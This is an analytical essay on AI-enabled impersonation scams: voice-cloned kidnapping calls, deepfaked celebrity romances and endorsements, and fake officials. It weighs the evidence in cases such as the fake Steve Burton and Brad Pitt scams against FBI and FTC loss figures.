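There are decent reasons to doubt that the voice was cloned. Apart from Del Mastro's certainty about the voice, the call closely resembles the ones Arbuthnot described in 2017, down to the transfers to Mexico, none of which exceeded $2,000. She remembers hearing that her daughter was sorry, was scared and loved her mom, which anyone's daughter might say. WZMQ 19 News' *Senators Warn of Scammers Using AI to Exploit People, Older Americans* (2026) also mentions a commotion in the background.

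The caller's question about panic attacks may matter most. In both of Del Mastro's written accounts, it comes before she hears the voice. The question prepared her for what she was about to hear and offered an explanation for anything in the voice that didn't sound like Sarah. The caller may have known something about Sarah, but Del Mastro doesn't say whether her daughter has panic attacks or whether the caller used Sarah's name before Del Mastro did.

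An Illinois mother went through almost the same call. *No One Believes She Was Victim Of An AI Clone Scam*, a post on the blog Frank on Fraud, retells her story from Reddit. She heard what sounded like her daughter crying and apologising, and then a man who said the girl had taken photographs at an accident while he was doing something illegal. He kept her driving for hours, had her send money from a Walmart, and kept changing the place where she could collect her daughter. Two families in different states heard nearly the same story, so the callers were probably following a script, which can be used on people they know nothing about.

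Reddit users told the Illinois mother that she was wrong to think the call used AI. A moderator argued that her mistake could be explained by emotion and by phone lines, which compress sound so heavily that many people sound alike. Others said nobody could yet run such a call with live AI speech. Frank on Fraud disagreed, citing a user who claimed to work in fraud prevention and said scammers type their replies and have software speak them almost at once. The dispute matters for the Illinois call because the mother said the voice had answered her. It matters less for Del Mastro's call because she reports only a few short phrases from the voice, which someone could have prepared in advance.

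The best argument that the voice was a clone is that it spoke quietly the second time Del Mastro heard it. An actor would have found it much harder to pass for Sarah in a quiet sentence than in a scream. Del Mastro is also a musician, and perhaps has a better ear than most people. But by then she had spent four hours believing that a cartel had her daughter, which may have made her easier to fool.

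In the best-known earlier case, it was also unclear whether the scammers used AI. In January 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, a mother in Arizona, heard what she took to be her 15-year-old daughter sobbing, and then a man who demanded $1 million. Other people at the scene reached the girl before DeStefano paid anything. CNN's *'Mom, these bad men have me'* (2023) reported that police had not verified any use of AI. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CNN that as far as he knew, no software could then clone a voice in a state of terror, though he couldn't rule it out. He was describing the tools of 2023, so his doubt is weak evidence about those of 2026. Malwarebytes' *Is AI being used for virtual kidnapping scams?* (2023) concluded that the evidence in the DeStefano case neither proved nor ruled out AI use.

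Forensic examiners can test whether a digital file is authentic, using clues such as location data (Michigan Public, 2026). But an ordinary phone call leaves no audio file unless somebody records it, and few people would think to do that during a ransom demand.

Investigators might learn more from phone records. If the caller used the same number to ring hundreds of other people that morning, they could hardly have had Sarah's voice ready. If they rang only Del Mastro, somebody had probably looked the family up first. The strongest proof of cloning would be a file of the cloned voice on a criminal's computer, or an account with a cloning company that holds a sample of Sarah speaking. Police would have to find the callers to get either. On the present evidence, the voice could plausibly have been a clone, an actress or a recording.

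### Police at gunpoint

The same gap appears in a case from Dover, Florida, where a mother lost $15,000 in July 2025 to someone posing as her daughter. The OECD monitor's entry, *AI Voice Cloning Scam Defrauds Florida Woman of $15,000* (2025), notes that the local news story called AI use likely, but in the next sentence describes the case as "a direct use of AI".

Two cases reported by authorities are somewhat stronger evidence of voice cloning. In September 2025 a woman in Lawrence, Kansas, told emergency dispatchers that a man had a gun to her mother's head and wanted money. The City of Lawrence's *AI Voice Cloning Scams Hit Lawrence* (2025) says that the call showed her mother's number, she heard her mother's voice in the background, and her brother received the same call. Their mother wasn't answering her phone.

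Officers tracked the phone to the mother's workplace and were about to surround the building when the phone began to move. They found her car on the road with a man in it and carried out a high-risk stop, in which police draw their weapons, order people to walk backwards towards them and handcuff them. Both occupants complied. The mother had been giving an acquaintance a lift to collect his car.

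On 17 July 2026, a resident of Boone County, Missouri, answered a call that displayed their daughter's name and number. A voice that sounded like the daughter's said she had been kidnapped at gunpoint, and a second voice demanded a ransom. Police found the daughter safe in Jefferson City, unaware of the call. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1615* (2026), which draws on information from the sheriff's office, records no payment or arrest.

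These callers had researched their targets. They knew which number belonged to a mother or a daughter, and in Lawrence they knew how to reach two of her children. They could also have looked for a recording of the relative's voice. But neither the city's account nor the database entry explains how anyone established that AI had produced the voice, and a faked caller ID would itself make a stranger sound more familiar.

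Court records provide little information about these scams. City of Lawrence officials say many such calls come from overseas, which makes them nearly impossible to trace. The clearest conviction predates cheap voice cloning. AARP reports that a federal court sentenced a Houston woman to seven years and four months for extorting money from parents with fake kidnappings.

### Altered proof-of-life photographs

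A kidnapper seeking a ransom may send proof of life, a picture or recording that shows the captive is alive. On 5 December 2025 the FBI warned in a public service announcement, *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims*, that criminals were faking such proof in virtual kidnapping scams.

In these cases the scammer texts the victim instead of calling, claims to have kidnapped a relative, and often threatens violence. The scammer then sends a photo or video that looks real but was made by altering pictures from social media or other public sites. Comparing it with real photographs often exposes the fake, because a tattoo or scar is missing or the body's proportions are wrong. Some scammers use messages that disappear after a set time to limit how long the family can examine the image. The FBI suggests taking a screenshot and trying to reach the relative before paying.

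The announcement doesn't mention AI. TechRadar's *FBI warns of kidnapping scams as hackers turn to AI* nevertheless said that, according to the FBI, criminals were using generative AI to make deepfake videos for this purpose. That was a guess about the method, but a plausible one, since the FBI later listed the announcement as further reading in the AI chapter of its annual report. A missing tattoo could result from an image generator's error or from hurried work in ordinary editing software. The FBI didn't say how many people had received such pictures or how much they had paid.

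It also warns that scammers may contact people who post information about a missing relative and give them false news. A fake picture can mislead a real search as well as cost the family money. Joseph Lestrange, who spent 32 years in law enforcement, told Michigan Public that a hostage could once prove they were alive by holding up the day's newspaper or speaking on the phone. AI can now fake either, so a family may doubt a real picture.

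### Five million dollars

The FBI's annual report puts losses to distress scams in 2025 at "over $5 million", about 0.6% of the $893 million in AI-related losses. The true share may be lower, because the report gives the figure in its AI chapter without specifying whether the complaints mentioned AI.

Briefly's *Crims using social media images in virtual kidnapping scams* cites an FBI count of 357 complaints about distress scams, or "emergency scams", in 2024, with losses of $2.7 million, or roughly $7,600 each. At that average, the $5 million in losses reported for 2025 would represent about 660 complaints. But the FBI files distress scams under romance fraud, and only 626 romance complaints of any kind carried the AI label that year. This suggests that either the average loss rose substantially or the $5 million includes many scams in which nobody mentioned AI.

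That figure may not include any virtual kidnappings. The FBI's definition of extortion covers threats of physical harm, so the FBI could well count a complaint like Del Mastro's as extortion instead. AI-related extortion losses were $2.9 million. Even if all of that came from virtual kidnappings, which is very unlikely, the two frauds together would make up less than 1% of the AI-related total. Some cases may also be among the complaints with no listed crime type.

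Journalists still put these calls first. Government Technology's *The FBI Is Now Tracking AI Scams, and the Losses Are Huge* opens with a phone call from a loved one in trouble, and Del Mastro is the first victim in The Independent's story. Part of the reason is probably that she was willing to be named and interviewed and to share family photographs, and her story was on national television the day the Journal's article appeared. Her story is also quick to tell and requires no knowledge of cryptocurrency, and anyone with a child can imagine getting the call.

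Ranking the harm by dollars would be misleading. The average AI-related investment complaint involves about 27 times what Del Mastro lost, but his $5,400 was all the couple had. In Lawrence, officers stopped an innocent woman as a suspected hostage, though the city mentions no payment. DeStefano lost no money, and police told her the call was a prank and no crime had taken place. According to The Independent, she told Congress that the story still made her shake months later. The Illinois mother slept for more than 24 hours after her call and then couldn't sleep without medication.

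Failed calls show up even less in the loss totals. About a million people reported imposter scams of every kind to the FTC in 2025, and roughly four in five of them had lost nothing (Quartz, 2026). Others never report, and even before AI the FBI had no precise count of virtual kidnappings, as Kushner found in *We Have Your Daughter*. A count of all calls received would describe this fraud better than a sum of losses, but the FBI doesn't publish one.

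## Impersonation of celebrities

Criminals need a recording of the person they imitate, and recordings of celebrities are easier to find than recordings of someone's daughter. Celebrity impersonation scams also tend to leave better evidence, because messages and video clips stay on the victim's phone.

The term "celebrity scam" covers two kinds of fraud. In a celebrity romance scam, someone posing as a celebrity courts a fan and asks for money. In a celebrity endorsement scam, scammers use a fake picture or video of a celebrity to promote an investment or product to the public.

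| | Celebrity romance scam | Celebrity endorsement scam |
|---|---|---|
| What the victim believes | A famous person loves them or needs their help | A famous person vouches for the offer |
| How trust builds | Private messages, calls and videos | The celebrity's reputation, then often a group of supposed fellow investors |
| How long it takes | Months, sometimes more than a year | Moments for an advert, weeks or months for an investment club |
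| How victims pay | Many payments by gift card, bank transfer, cash or cryptocurrency | Buying shares, sending cryptocurrency to a fake platform, or paying for a product |
| Likely FBI crime type | Confidence/Romance | Investment, or for products probably non-delivery or counterfeiting |
| All AI-related losses of that type in 2025 | $19.0m | $632.0m for investment |

The losses in the last row come from the FBI's annual report and include scams that did not involve celebrities. The two frauds can overlap. For example, a fake film star might court a fan for months and then recommend a trading platform.

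### Abigail Ruvalcaba and the false Steve Burton

Abigail Ruvalcaba lived with her husband in a condominium in Harbor City, Los Angeles. She regularly watched the soap opera *General Hospital*, in which Steve Burton has played Jason Morgan since 1991. Someone claiming to be Burton messaged her on Facebook and later moved the conversation to WhatsApp.

Ozebek (2025) reported the case for the television station ABC7 on 27 August in *Woman conned out of life savings by scammers using AI*. Ruvalcaba was 66 at the time. The scammer had written that he wanted to spend the rest of his life with her. He said he had lost properties in the Los Angeles fires and promised her a beach house. She thought Burton needed money so they could buy a home together. Her daughter, Vivian, told ABC7 that Ruvalcaba believed the story about the fires because she had suffered from bipolar disorder for years.

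A Los Angeles police report put the money she sent at no less than $81,304, in gift cards, cash and bitcoin. Her daughter, Vivian, later told Knutsson in an interview, reported in *LA woman scammed out of $81K and condo by fake celebrity impersonator*, that she had found about 110 gift cards in a sandwich bag, worth between $25 and $500 each. Her mother had bought them with credit cards and had told neither her husband nor Vivian about the relationship. When Vivian started asking questions, her mother said it was none of her business.

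### What the video added

Vivian saved one of the scammer's videos. ABC7 showed it to AI experts, who agreed that someone had probably used software to clone Burton's voice and image. Burton watched it too and said it sounded like his voice, "100%". The evidence of AI is much stronger here than in the Del Mastro case.

It's harder to say how much the videos contributed to the loss. In the saved clip, the false Burton tells Ruvalcaba, "I had to make this video to make you happy, my love", which suggests they were already close. KTLA's *California woman loses home after being scammed by AI deepfake* (2025) says she had met him on Facebook more than a year earlier, probably by the summer of 2024. Ozebek dates the first videos to October 2024, so if both are right, the relationship began before the videos. But Ozebek also writes that after the videos started, Ruvalcaba came to think Burton loved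 her, so the videos may have convinced her.

The scammer could ask for money without a video. In the text messages ABC7 published, he talked about the beach house and the sale of her home. Romance scams can also work with ordinary photographs of someone who isn't famous. FRONTLINE's *Scammers Stole His Image To Lure the Lovesick* (2026) is about Hunter, whose pictures scammers have used in hundreds of fake profiles over more than eight years.

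The video gave Vivian's mother a reason to trust the scammer over her own daughter. When Vivian tried to stop the scam by telling her the video was AI, her mother replied that it was Burton's face and voice and that she watched him on television all the time. She also thought her phone calls with him proved he was real. Even after accepting that it was a scam, she told KTLA that the video still looked real to her.

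Knutsson calls the clip the video "that changed everything", but in his account it first comes up when Vivian threatens to go to the police, after the $81,000 was gone.

### The sale of the condominium

In early 2025, Ruvalcaba texted the scammer that she had refused when he once suggested selling her home, but that she no longer cared. He replied that he would support her if a sale would bring them closer to what they both wanted. Vivian says he pressed her mother to sell.

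Ruvalcaba sold the home to a property company for $350,000. According to Knutsson, similar homes were worth closer to $550,000. Vivian told KTLA that the sale took less than three weeks. Ruvalcaba's husband was still living there but didn't sign the documents. Ruvalcaba texted the buyer not to park in the driveway because her husband might see the car on a doorbell camera.

Vivian discovered the scam in February 2025, days before her mother was due to send the scammer $70,000 from the sale. She stopped that payment, and there is no good evidence that he received any of the sale money. Several later accounts nevertheless inflated the amount he took:

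- The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1194* says that Ruvalcaba transferred the proceeds to him.
- eWeek's *AI Deepfake Scam Featuring Soap Opera Star Drained Woman of $431,000* (2025) seems to have added the full sale price to the $81,000.
- The OECD's *AI Deepfake Scam Impersonating Soap Star Causes Woman to Lose Life Savings* (2025) says she sent more than $150,000, which is about what one gets by adding the $70,000 that Vivian stopped.

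If the estimate of the home's value is right, the low price cost the family about $200,000, more than twice what the scammer got. That money went to the buyer, who was not part of the scam, according to Knutsson. It isn't known whether the family filed a complaint with IC3. A complaint might not have included this loss, since the form's questions are about payments to the criminal.

The family's finances after the sale are unclear. KTLA reported that $45,000 remained on the mortgage, while Knutsson said the home was paid off. Even after repaying that amount, Ruvalcaba should have had about $305,000 before costs. Yet Vivian told ABC7 that her mother was "in complete debt" and would have to file for bankruptcy. Ozebek doesn't explain how that fits with the money from the sale.

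Vivian held power of attorney for her mother and sent the people involved in the sale three letters from doctors saying her mother lacked the capacity to make such decisions, but the company had already resold the condo. Vivian says the new owner offered it back for $100,000 more than they had paid, which the family couldn't afford.

Abigail and her daughter sued to reverse the sale, arguing that Abigail could not tell fact from fiction and so could not make a valid contract. The buyers' lawyer disputes this. The case was undecided when Knutsson wrote, and by then the couple had lost their home. Abigail was living with relatives in another state, and her husband, in his mid-seventies, was still working.

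The Independent correctly reported the $81,000 and $200,000 figures in June 2026 but left out her illness and the lawsuit. Leaving out the illness makes the deepfake seem to explain more of what happened than it does.

### The French "Brad Pitt" case

A French woman known as Anne lost far more to someone posing as the actor Brad Pitt. She told her story on the TF1 programme *Sept à Huit* in January 2025. Euronews describes her as a 53-year-old interior designer who believed that she was in a relationship with Pitt and that he needed money for cancer treatment. According to Hollywood Life, the scammers said Pitt's ex-wife, Angelina Jolie, had frozen his bank accounts.

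The usual figure for Anne's loss is €830,000, which Mouriquand (2025) also gives in *Brad Pitt responds to French woman scammed by his AI likeness*. That was about $854,000 at the exchange rate then, so reports of $850,000 are a fair rounding. Dexerto's *Brad Pitt begs fans to be cautious after identity scam* mentions only €9,000 for "customs charges" and €775,000 from her divorce settlement, which together are €46,000 less than the usual figure.

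The total could still be right despite the missing €46,000. Bidard, in *Woman defrauded of €830,000 by fake Brad Pitt sues two banks*, reports that Anne made 18 payments, with references to a supposed kidney operation. Dexerto may have listed the most striking sums and left out smaller ones. A full list of the payments would show whether the total is right, but the coverage doesn't include one.

The reports differ on other details too. Bidard says Anne comes from the Var, in the south of France, and has filed a complaint against two banks for failing to question the transfers. Financial News' *French woman in her 50s loses €830,000 to 'fake' Brad Pitt* (2026), citing the broadcaster BFM TV, says she lives in Réunion, a French island in the Indian Ocean, and was still preparing to sue. It dates the first messages, on Instagram, to 2023.

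The fake pictures of Pitt were poor. Fortune (2025) reported that people on social media ridiculed the selfies from a hospital bed so much that TF1 took the programme off its websites. The clip of Burton was far more convincing, but Anne lost about ten times as much as Ruvalcaba sent. In these two cases, the quality of the fake mattered less than how much money the victim had access to, and Anne had just received a divorce settlement.

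Anne disputes that she fell in love with a fake Brad Pitt. She told the newspaper Le Figaro that she "just wanted to help someone", but Dexerto says she had agreed to marry him. The difference would hardly matter to the FBI's classification, because its Confidence/Romance type isn't limited to love affairs.

Similar cases have continued. In October 2026, TechRadar's *‘She lost a lot of money. She almost lost her house’* described a woman who believed for a year that she was dating the singer Jon Bon Jovi.

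### Endorsements and investment clubs

According to the FBI's annual report, investment clubs use AI-made endorsements by celebrities and chief executives on social media and in video calls. The report doesn't give examples or state how often this happens, but it refers readers to the FBI's public service announcement *Fraudsters Target US Stock Investors through Investment Clubs Accessed on Social Media* (3 July 2025).

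In these scams, an investment club is an online group that claims to share stock tips. A victim sees an advert on social media, or gets a text that seems to have been sent by mistake, and joins a group on a messaging app. Some of the other members may be bots or fake accounts. The organisers may pose as a real brokerage firm or as well-known stock analysts, and they urge members to buy a particular low-priced stock over several weeks or months.

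The organisers already own a large amount of that stock. As members buy, the price rises. The organisers then sell at a profit, the price collapses, and the members are left with shares worth far less than they paid. The FBI calls this a "ramp-and-dump".

Victims of this fraud buy real shares, presumably through an ordinary broker, and the organisers profit by selling theirs at the inflated price, so a victim may never send money directly to a criminal. On a fake cryptocurrency platform, the victim's deposit goes straight to the scammers. A celebrity video could draw people into either fraud.

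The celebrity also plays a smaller part than in a romance scam. A fake endorsement only has to interest someone enough to join the group, where the apparent experts and fellow investors can do the persuading. The victim never has to talk to the supposed celebrity.

The July announcement mentions neither AI nor celebrities; its closest reference is to "well-known stock analysts". The announcement is good evidence of how the clubs work, but the evidence that they use AI-made celebrities comes from the later annual report.

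The announcement also says that complaints mentioning ramp-and-dump fraud had risen by at least 300% from 2024. The FBI didn't give the number of complaints, and this evidence doesn't show that AI caused the rise. FINRA, which regulates American brokers, had seen a sharp increase in complaints about fraudulent investment groups since autumn 2023. It describes people who pose as registered investment professionals and advertise on Instagram and Facebook before moving the conversation to WhatsApp.

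### What the loss totals can show

The FBI has no crime type or label for celebrity impersonation and publishes no total for it. Its other figures set only loose limits.

People whose complaints mentioned AI reported losing $19.0 million to romance scams. Those that impersonated celebrities probably cost much less than that, because the total also includes scams with invented lovers and some distress scams. Reported losses to investment scams were $632.0 million, which is the most that fake celebrity endorsements of investments could have cost.

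The FBI counted about 1,600 complaints about investment clubs in 2025, whether or not they mentioned AI. Losses totaled $160 million, or about $100,000 per complaint. Even if every complaint had involved an AI-generated celebrity, investment clubs would account for only about a quarter of the $632 million lost to AI-related investment scams. At least $472 million came from other investment scams, and the FBI doesn't say how many of those impersonated celebrities.

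Endorsement scams probably cost victims more than celebrity romance scams. Losses involving fake endorsements would exceed all AI-related romance scam losses if they made up just over 3% of AI-related investment losses. This comparison leaves out complaints that listed no crime type or didn't mention AI.

Many celebrity scams may never be recorded as AI-related. Burton told ABC7 that he knew of hundreds of women who had lost money to people posing as him, while the FBI counted 626 AI-related romance complaints in total for 2025. Burton didn't say what period he was counting or how many of the scammers used AI, but his figure covers impersonations of only one soap actor. Either these scams are badly underreported, or most of them use only ordinary photographs and text, or victims don't mention AI when they complain.

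Fake endorsements of products are harder still to find in the figures. They would probably fall under non-payment or non-delivery, which had $3.7 million in AI-related losses, or under counterfeiting. A buyer who loses $40 on a face cream that never arrives may not report it to the FBI.

### Emily Hart

The Independent's story also included Emily Hart, a fake influencer. Hart was supposedly a nurse from Buffalo who lived in New York City. Her Instagram posts were about ice fishing, beer and deporting immigrants, and she often wore the red cap of Donald Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement. Her creator, who goes by Sam, is a 22-year-old medical student in northern India. The Independent called him a nursing student, perhaps confusing him with Hart.

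Sam created Hart in January 2026 with help from Google's AI model Gemini. In KQED's *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1*, he says he used Instagram to attract men to Fanvue, a subscription site where he sold AI-generated nude pictures of her. Some of the men also tipped $10 or $20. ThePrint's *How an Indian med student made MAGA dream girl Emily Hart* (2026), drawing on a WIRED report of 21 April, puts his earnings at a few thousand dollars a month.

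The pictures of Hart didn't show a real person, so they were not deepfakes, and this was not celebrity impersonation. The Daily Beast's *Scammer Dupes ‘Dumb’ MAGA Men With AI Model* says that Hart was "inspired by" the actresses Jennifer Lawrence and Sydney Sweeney. But Sam didn't pass her off as either of them, and there is no sign that any subscriber thought he was paying a film star.

Whether it was fraud depends on what the subscribers believed when they paid. Sam told KQED that he disclosed on Fanvue that Hart was AI-generated, and that two or three people replied that they had guessed and didn't care. Ej Dickson, who wrote the WIRED story, thinks most of the men didn't mind. But Sam said he told people after they had subscribed, and the Instagram account had no AI label. Dickson said subscribers confided in Hart about their marriages and dead relatives, and she thought Sam felt guilty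 about deceiving them.

Any subscribers who believed Hart was a real, lonely nurse were deceived much as Ruvalcaba was, though probably for far less money, while any who knew she was invented got the pictures they paid for. Nobody has published a count of how many knew, and Sam is the only source for what he told them.

The OECD's *AI-Generated Influencer 'Emily Hart' Used to Scam MAGA Supporters* (2026) is more definite, calling the account a scam and saying it was banned for fraudulent activity. This summary is also AI-written, and a platform's ban is weaker evidence than a court's finding of fraud. The Independent introduced Hart as an example of fictional influencers who persuade people to invest in fake businesses or support non-existent work, but Sam was selling subscriptions to pictures that existed.

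Some invented influencers involve the likeness of real people. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She's made with AI* (2026) describes Jessica Foster, a fictional soldier who appears in one picture walking beside Trump. Foster doesn't imitate a real person, but the picture is still a deepfake of Trump. *TikTok And Instagram Nix AI-Influencers That Cosplay Black Women* (Hill, 2026) reports on AI-generated influencers that appear to use real Black women's content without their consent. The women copied don't have to be famous, and the AI influencers' followers may not know that a real person was copied.

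## Impersonation of officials and employers

A deepfake of a film star works because the victim already knows the star's face. Few people know how any particular FBI agent looks or sounds, so a criminal posing as an ordinary agent has little need to imitate a real one. Malwarebytes nevertheless listed government impersonation among the old frauds that AI had "supercharged". Complaints about government impersonation have risen steeply, but very few of them mention AI.

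### Fear and obedience

People who pay a false official are mostly afraid of the law or used to doing what officials tell them, whereas those who pay a false kidnapper or a false grandson do it for someone they love. The Villager's *Westlake Police Scam the Scammers in $200K Gold Bust* (2026) describes a woman in Westlake, Ohio, whose callers ordered her "under penalty of law" to keep an investigation secret, even from other police. She bought almost $200,000 worth of gold and handed it to "agents" who came to her home over three days around New Year 2026. The scammers had also told her to say the withdrawals were for remodelling her house.

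Scammers who impersonate officials need secrecy because their claims are easy to check. Anyone can call a government agency's public number and ask whether the agent or the case exists. Checking a call from a supposed relative can be harder, because the real relative may not answer the phone. WTOP's *‘They took it all from me’* (2026) reports that false federal agents kept Sahadev, a 69-year-old man in Montgomery County, Maryland, isolated for days. They sent him fake identification and used several phone numbers, and he handed over everything.

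The Justice Department describes similar methods in a case against two men accused of targeting older people in four states. Some victims were threatened with criminal charges. They turned their savings into cash or gold, and the defendants or their partners allegedly drove hundreds of miles from Toledo, Ohio, to collect it.

Scammers posing as officials also offer to protect people's money. The FTC (2026) says that some of the costliest impersonation scams start with a fake security alert that leads people to move money to "protect" it, and that they often lose everything they can access. The Westlake woman believed that the government would hold her gold and return it when the investigation ended. People who think they are keeping their savings safe have no reason to stop partway, as they might after paying a ransom of a set amount.

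These frauds can work with very little technology. Leslie Fumega, 78, owns no computer and doesn't use email. AARP's *How a Connecticut Woman Lost $165,000 in an FBI Impersonation Scam* traces her loss to a phone call on 24 May. In 2025, the FBI counted about 725 complaints about couriers who collect gold in person for people posing as officials or tech support staff. The losses came to $311.8 million, or roughly $430,000 per complaint.

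### How much of the rise involves AI?

The FBI's figures for government impersonation nearly doubled in a year. Those of the FTC rose much more slowly.

| Government impersonation | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the FBI | 17,367 | 32,424 | up 87% |
| Losses reported to the FBI | $405.6m | $797.9m | up 97% |
| AI-related complaints to the FBI | no count | 260 | unknown |
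| AI-related losses reported to the FBI | no count | $7.1m | unknown |
| Losses reported to the FTC | $789m | about $920m | up 17% |

The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related if it simply mentions AI. Such complaints made up 0.8% of the complaints in 2025 and 0.9% of the losses. If there had been none in 2024, and all 260 people who filed them in 2025 would have kept their money without AI, then AI would explain 1.7% of the increase in complaints from 2024 and 1.8% of the increase in losses.

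The AI label must miss some cases, and probably misses more here than in family scams. A victim who learns that the agent they paid was fake may still not know whether they were speaking to a person or a program.

Still, for AI to account for half of the rise, it would need to have played a part in about 7,500 of the additional complaints, 29 times as many as the FBI labelled as involving AI. That is possible if criminals now routinely use chatbots to write their scripts and messages. But the FBI's figures provide no evidence of it, and only two sentences of its September 2026 announcement on the impersonation of officials mentioned AI.

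Some of the coverage linked these scams to AI anyway. Moneywise (2026) describes a man who lost $69,000 to what it calls an "AI-enabled government impersonation scam", and says that complaints "more than doubled" in 2025, though they rose by 87%. The Independent wrote that the FBI's report had found these schemes becoming more common and more sophisticated. The FBI's figures support the claim that they became more common, but the newspaper quoted Dressler, who works for the cyber risk company Resilience, to support the claim that they became more sophisticated.

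The FTC (2026) said that reports of government impostors rose by 40% in 2025, "thanks in part" to text messages about overdue road tolls. These messages imitate real toll programmes and threaten late fees or a suspended vehicle registration. AARP reports that criminals running a toll scam in Ohio used the area codes around the state's turnpike, which can make a message look local.

Toll messages can't explain much of the rise in losses reported to the FBI, though. The average loss rose slightly, from about $23,400 to $24,600, and it would have fallen if most of the new complaints had been about small toll payments.

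Call centres are a more likely explanation for the large losses. The FBI classes both government impersonation and tech support fraud as call centre crimes, and worked with Indian police on about 175 arrests in 2025. One network in Noida, near Delhi, posed as tech support and as American agencies, including the Social Security Administration. It took more than $48.7 million, according to complaints to IC3, almost seven times the AI-related losses from all government impersonation that year. But the FBI doesn't say how much call centre activity grew, so this too is only a plausible explanation.

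Part of the rise in the FBI's figure may come from a change in reporting. Losses reported to the FTC were almost twice those reported to the FBI in 2024, but only 15% higher in 2025. If scammers posing as officials had taken twice as much money, the FTC's figure would probably have risen by more than 17%. More victims may have gone to IC3, or its analysts may have assigned more complaints to this crime type. A few very large losses could also have raised the FBI's total. The FTC's 17% increase and the FBI's 97% increase can't both be good estimates of how much the fraud grew, and neither agency explains the difference.

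### What the FTC's $3.5 billion covers

The FTC gives a much larger figure, $3.5 billion, for reported losses to "imposter scams" in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 total. This figure covers more than fake officials. Government impersonators took about $920 million, and business impersonators took nearly $1 billion, with fake banks causing the largest losses among the latter. The remaining $1.6 billion or so went to other impostors, including the romance scammers described in PYMNTS's *FTC Sounds Alarm as Imposter Scams Steal $3.5 Billion*.

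The FBI counts these frauds separately. Romance scams have their own crime type, and government impersonation covers only criminals who pose as officials to collect or extort money. The FTC figure to compare with the FBI's $798 million is therefore $920 million. Adding the two would be wrong because a victim can report the same loss to both agencies.

The FTC's data can't settle the question about AI either. AARP notes that the agency doesn't separate AI-fuelled fraud from other fraud.

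Citing a Microsoft report, AARP says its helpline received 20,400 reports of business and government impostors in 2025 and 700 of people posing as family, a ratio of about 29 to 1. Callers to a helpline for older people aren't representative of the public, but that ratio is hard to reconcile with the prominence in the news of scams that clone a daughter's voice.

The same AARP article cites IC3 for a 2024 figure of $785 million for "fake unpaid bills and undelivered packages," which it describes as impostor scams. This looks like a misreading of the FBI's non-payment and non-delivery category, for which the FBI recorded $785.4 million that year. The category covers sellers who were never paid and buyers who never received their goods, whether or not anyone was impersonated.

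### The Ohio case

A 93-year-old woman in Ohio lost $1.5 million to someone posing as an FBI official. According to The Independent, the impersonator convinced her that criminals were after her assets. To keep her money safe, she was told, she had to drain her bank accounts and deposit the money in cryptocurrency ATMs, which convert cash into cryptocurrency.

The Independent told her story under the heading "Fake government officials", after saying that fraudsters had used AI to impersonate government workers more convincingly. Sohail relied on The Independent for the case, so his article adds no evidence that AI was involved.

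The law firm Meyer Wilson Werning is closer to the facts. One of its partners, Courtney Werning, represents a 93-year-old client who lost $1.5 million and is almost certainly the same woman. The Wall Street Journal quoted Werning in its coverage. The firm attributes the client's loss to government impersonation and doesn't mention AI when describing it.

No source found for this case says that the criminals used AI. They may have used it without her knowing, perhaps to write a script or change an accent. But AI isn't needed to explain the known facts, since she had no real agent's voice to compare with the caller's and the payment method was already established. In 2025, the FBI received 13,460 complaints about cryptocurrency ATMs, with $389 million in losses, two-thirds of it from people aged 60 or over.

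The AI-related total of $7.1 million is small enough that a single complaint of this size, if mislabeled as AI-related, would have made up about a fifth of it.

### Messages from senior officials

Cloning an official's voice makes more sense when the target knows the official. On 15 May 2025, the FBI warned in a public service announcement that since April, "malicious actors" had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages that claimed to come from senior American officials. Many recipients were current or former senior officials or their contacts, and some would have heard the real person speak in meetings or on television.

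The sender of these messages builds rapport instead of frightening the target, then suggests moving to another messaging platform and supplies a malicious link to do so. The sender aims to get into the target's accounts, and can then find other officials' contact details and approach them as someone they trust.

By 19 December the FBI had traced the activity back to at least 2023. In its new announcement, it added that after the first message the impostor briefly discussed a subject the target knew well and almost immediately asked to continue on an encrypted app such as Signal or WhatsApp. There the impostor might ask about trade and security negotiations, offer a meeting with the president, or say that a company was considering the target for its board. These approaches appeal to ambition and professional vanity, so a warning about urgent demands for money wouldn't bring them to mind.

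The impostors then asked some targets for a copy of their passport, or for a code that would let the impostor copy their contact list. They told others to wire money abroad or to introduce them to an acquaintance. Some also asked about policy, which suggests that they wanted information more than money, though the FBI didn't identify them.

This is the FBI's firmest statement about cloned official voices, because the agency said outright that the messages were AI-generated. But it didn't explain how it knew, how many people received them or whether the voices persuaded anyone who would have ignored a text. The loss figures also leave out much of the harm. A stolen contact list has no dollar value on a complaint form, and a message meant to gain access to an account doesn't fit the FBI's definition of government impersonation, which requires an attempt to get money.

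The FBI reports $798 million in losses to government impersonation, of which $7.1 million was related to AI. That small share is evidence that AI impersonations of Cabinet members did not cause much of the total, and nothing in the FBI's figures suggests they did. But a reader could easily think so, because the FBI refers to the May announcement directly beneath the $798 million figure.

### Fake videos of the FBI

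On 20 July 2026, the FBI updated an April 2025 notice about scammers who pose as IC3 staff. It warned of AI-generated videos on a social media platform in which a senior FBI leader appeared to encourage people to submit complaints on a copy of IC3's website.

The copy resembled the real site, but only its complaint form worked, and every other link led back to the home page. The form had fields for a name, phone number, email address, type of scam and estimated loss. Visitors then received a reference number and a promise that someone would be in touch.

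With those few questions, scammers can compile a list of people who have already fallen for a fraud and how much each one lost. Almost everyone who complained to the FBI about the wider scheme said the scammers claimed to have recovered their money or offered to help get it back, which makes the scheme a recovery scam.

In another version, which needs no video, a victim who realises what is happening threatens to report the scammers to the FBI. Soon afterwards, the scammers use that information to pose as an FBI agent, contacting the victim on Facebook Messenger with a link to "update" the report. The link may carry malicious code or collect more financial details.

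The AI-generated video works much like a celebrity endorsement, drawing people to the site so that scammers can take their money in later contact. The scheme predates the July warning, since the FBI published a notice about fake IC3 websites in September 2025. The bureau did not say how many people saw the videos or how much they lost, so it is unclear from the announcement how much AI added.

The FBI counted 10,516 complaints about recovery scams in general in 2025, with losses of $1.4 billion, and reported an increase in complaints about people posing as government officials and recovery firms. It lists the count among its cryptocurrency trends because recovery scams aren't a separate crime type. The average loss of about $133,000 per complaint is probably far more than the recovery scammers took, since the losses may include money from the original fraud.

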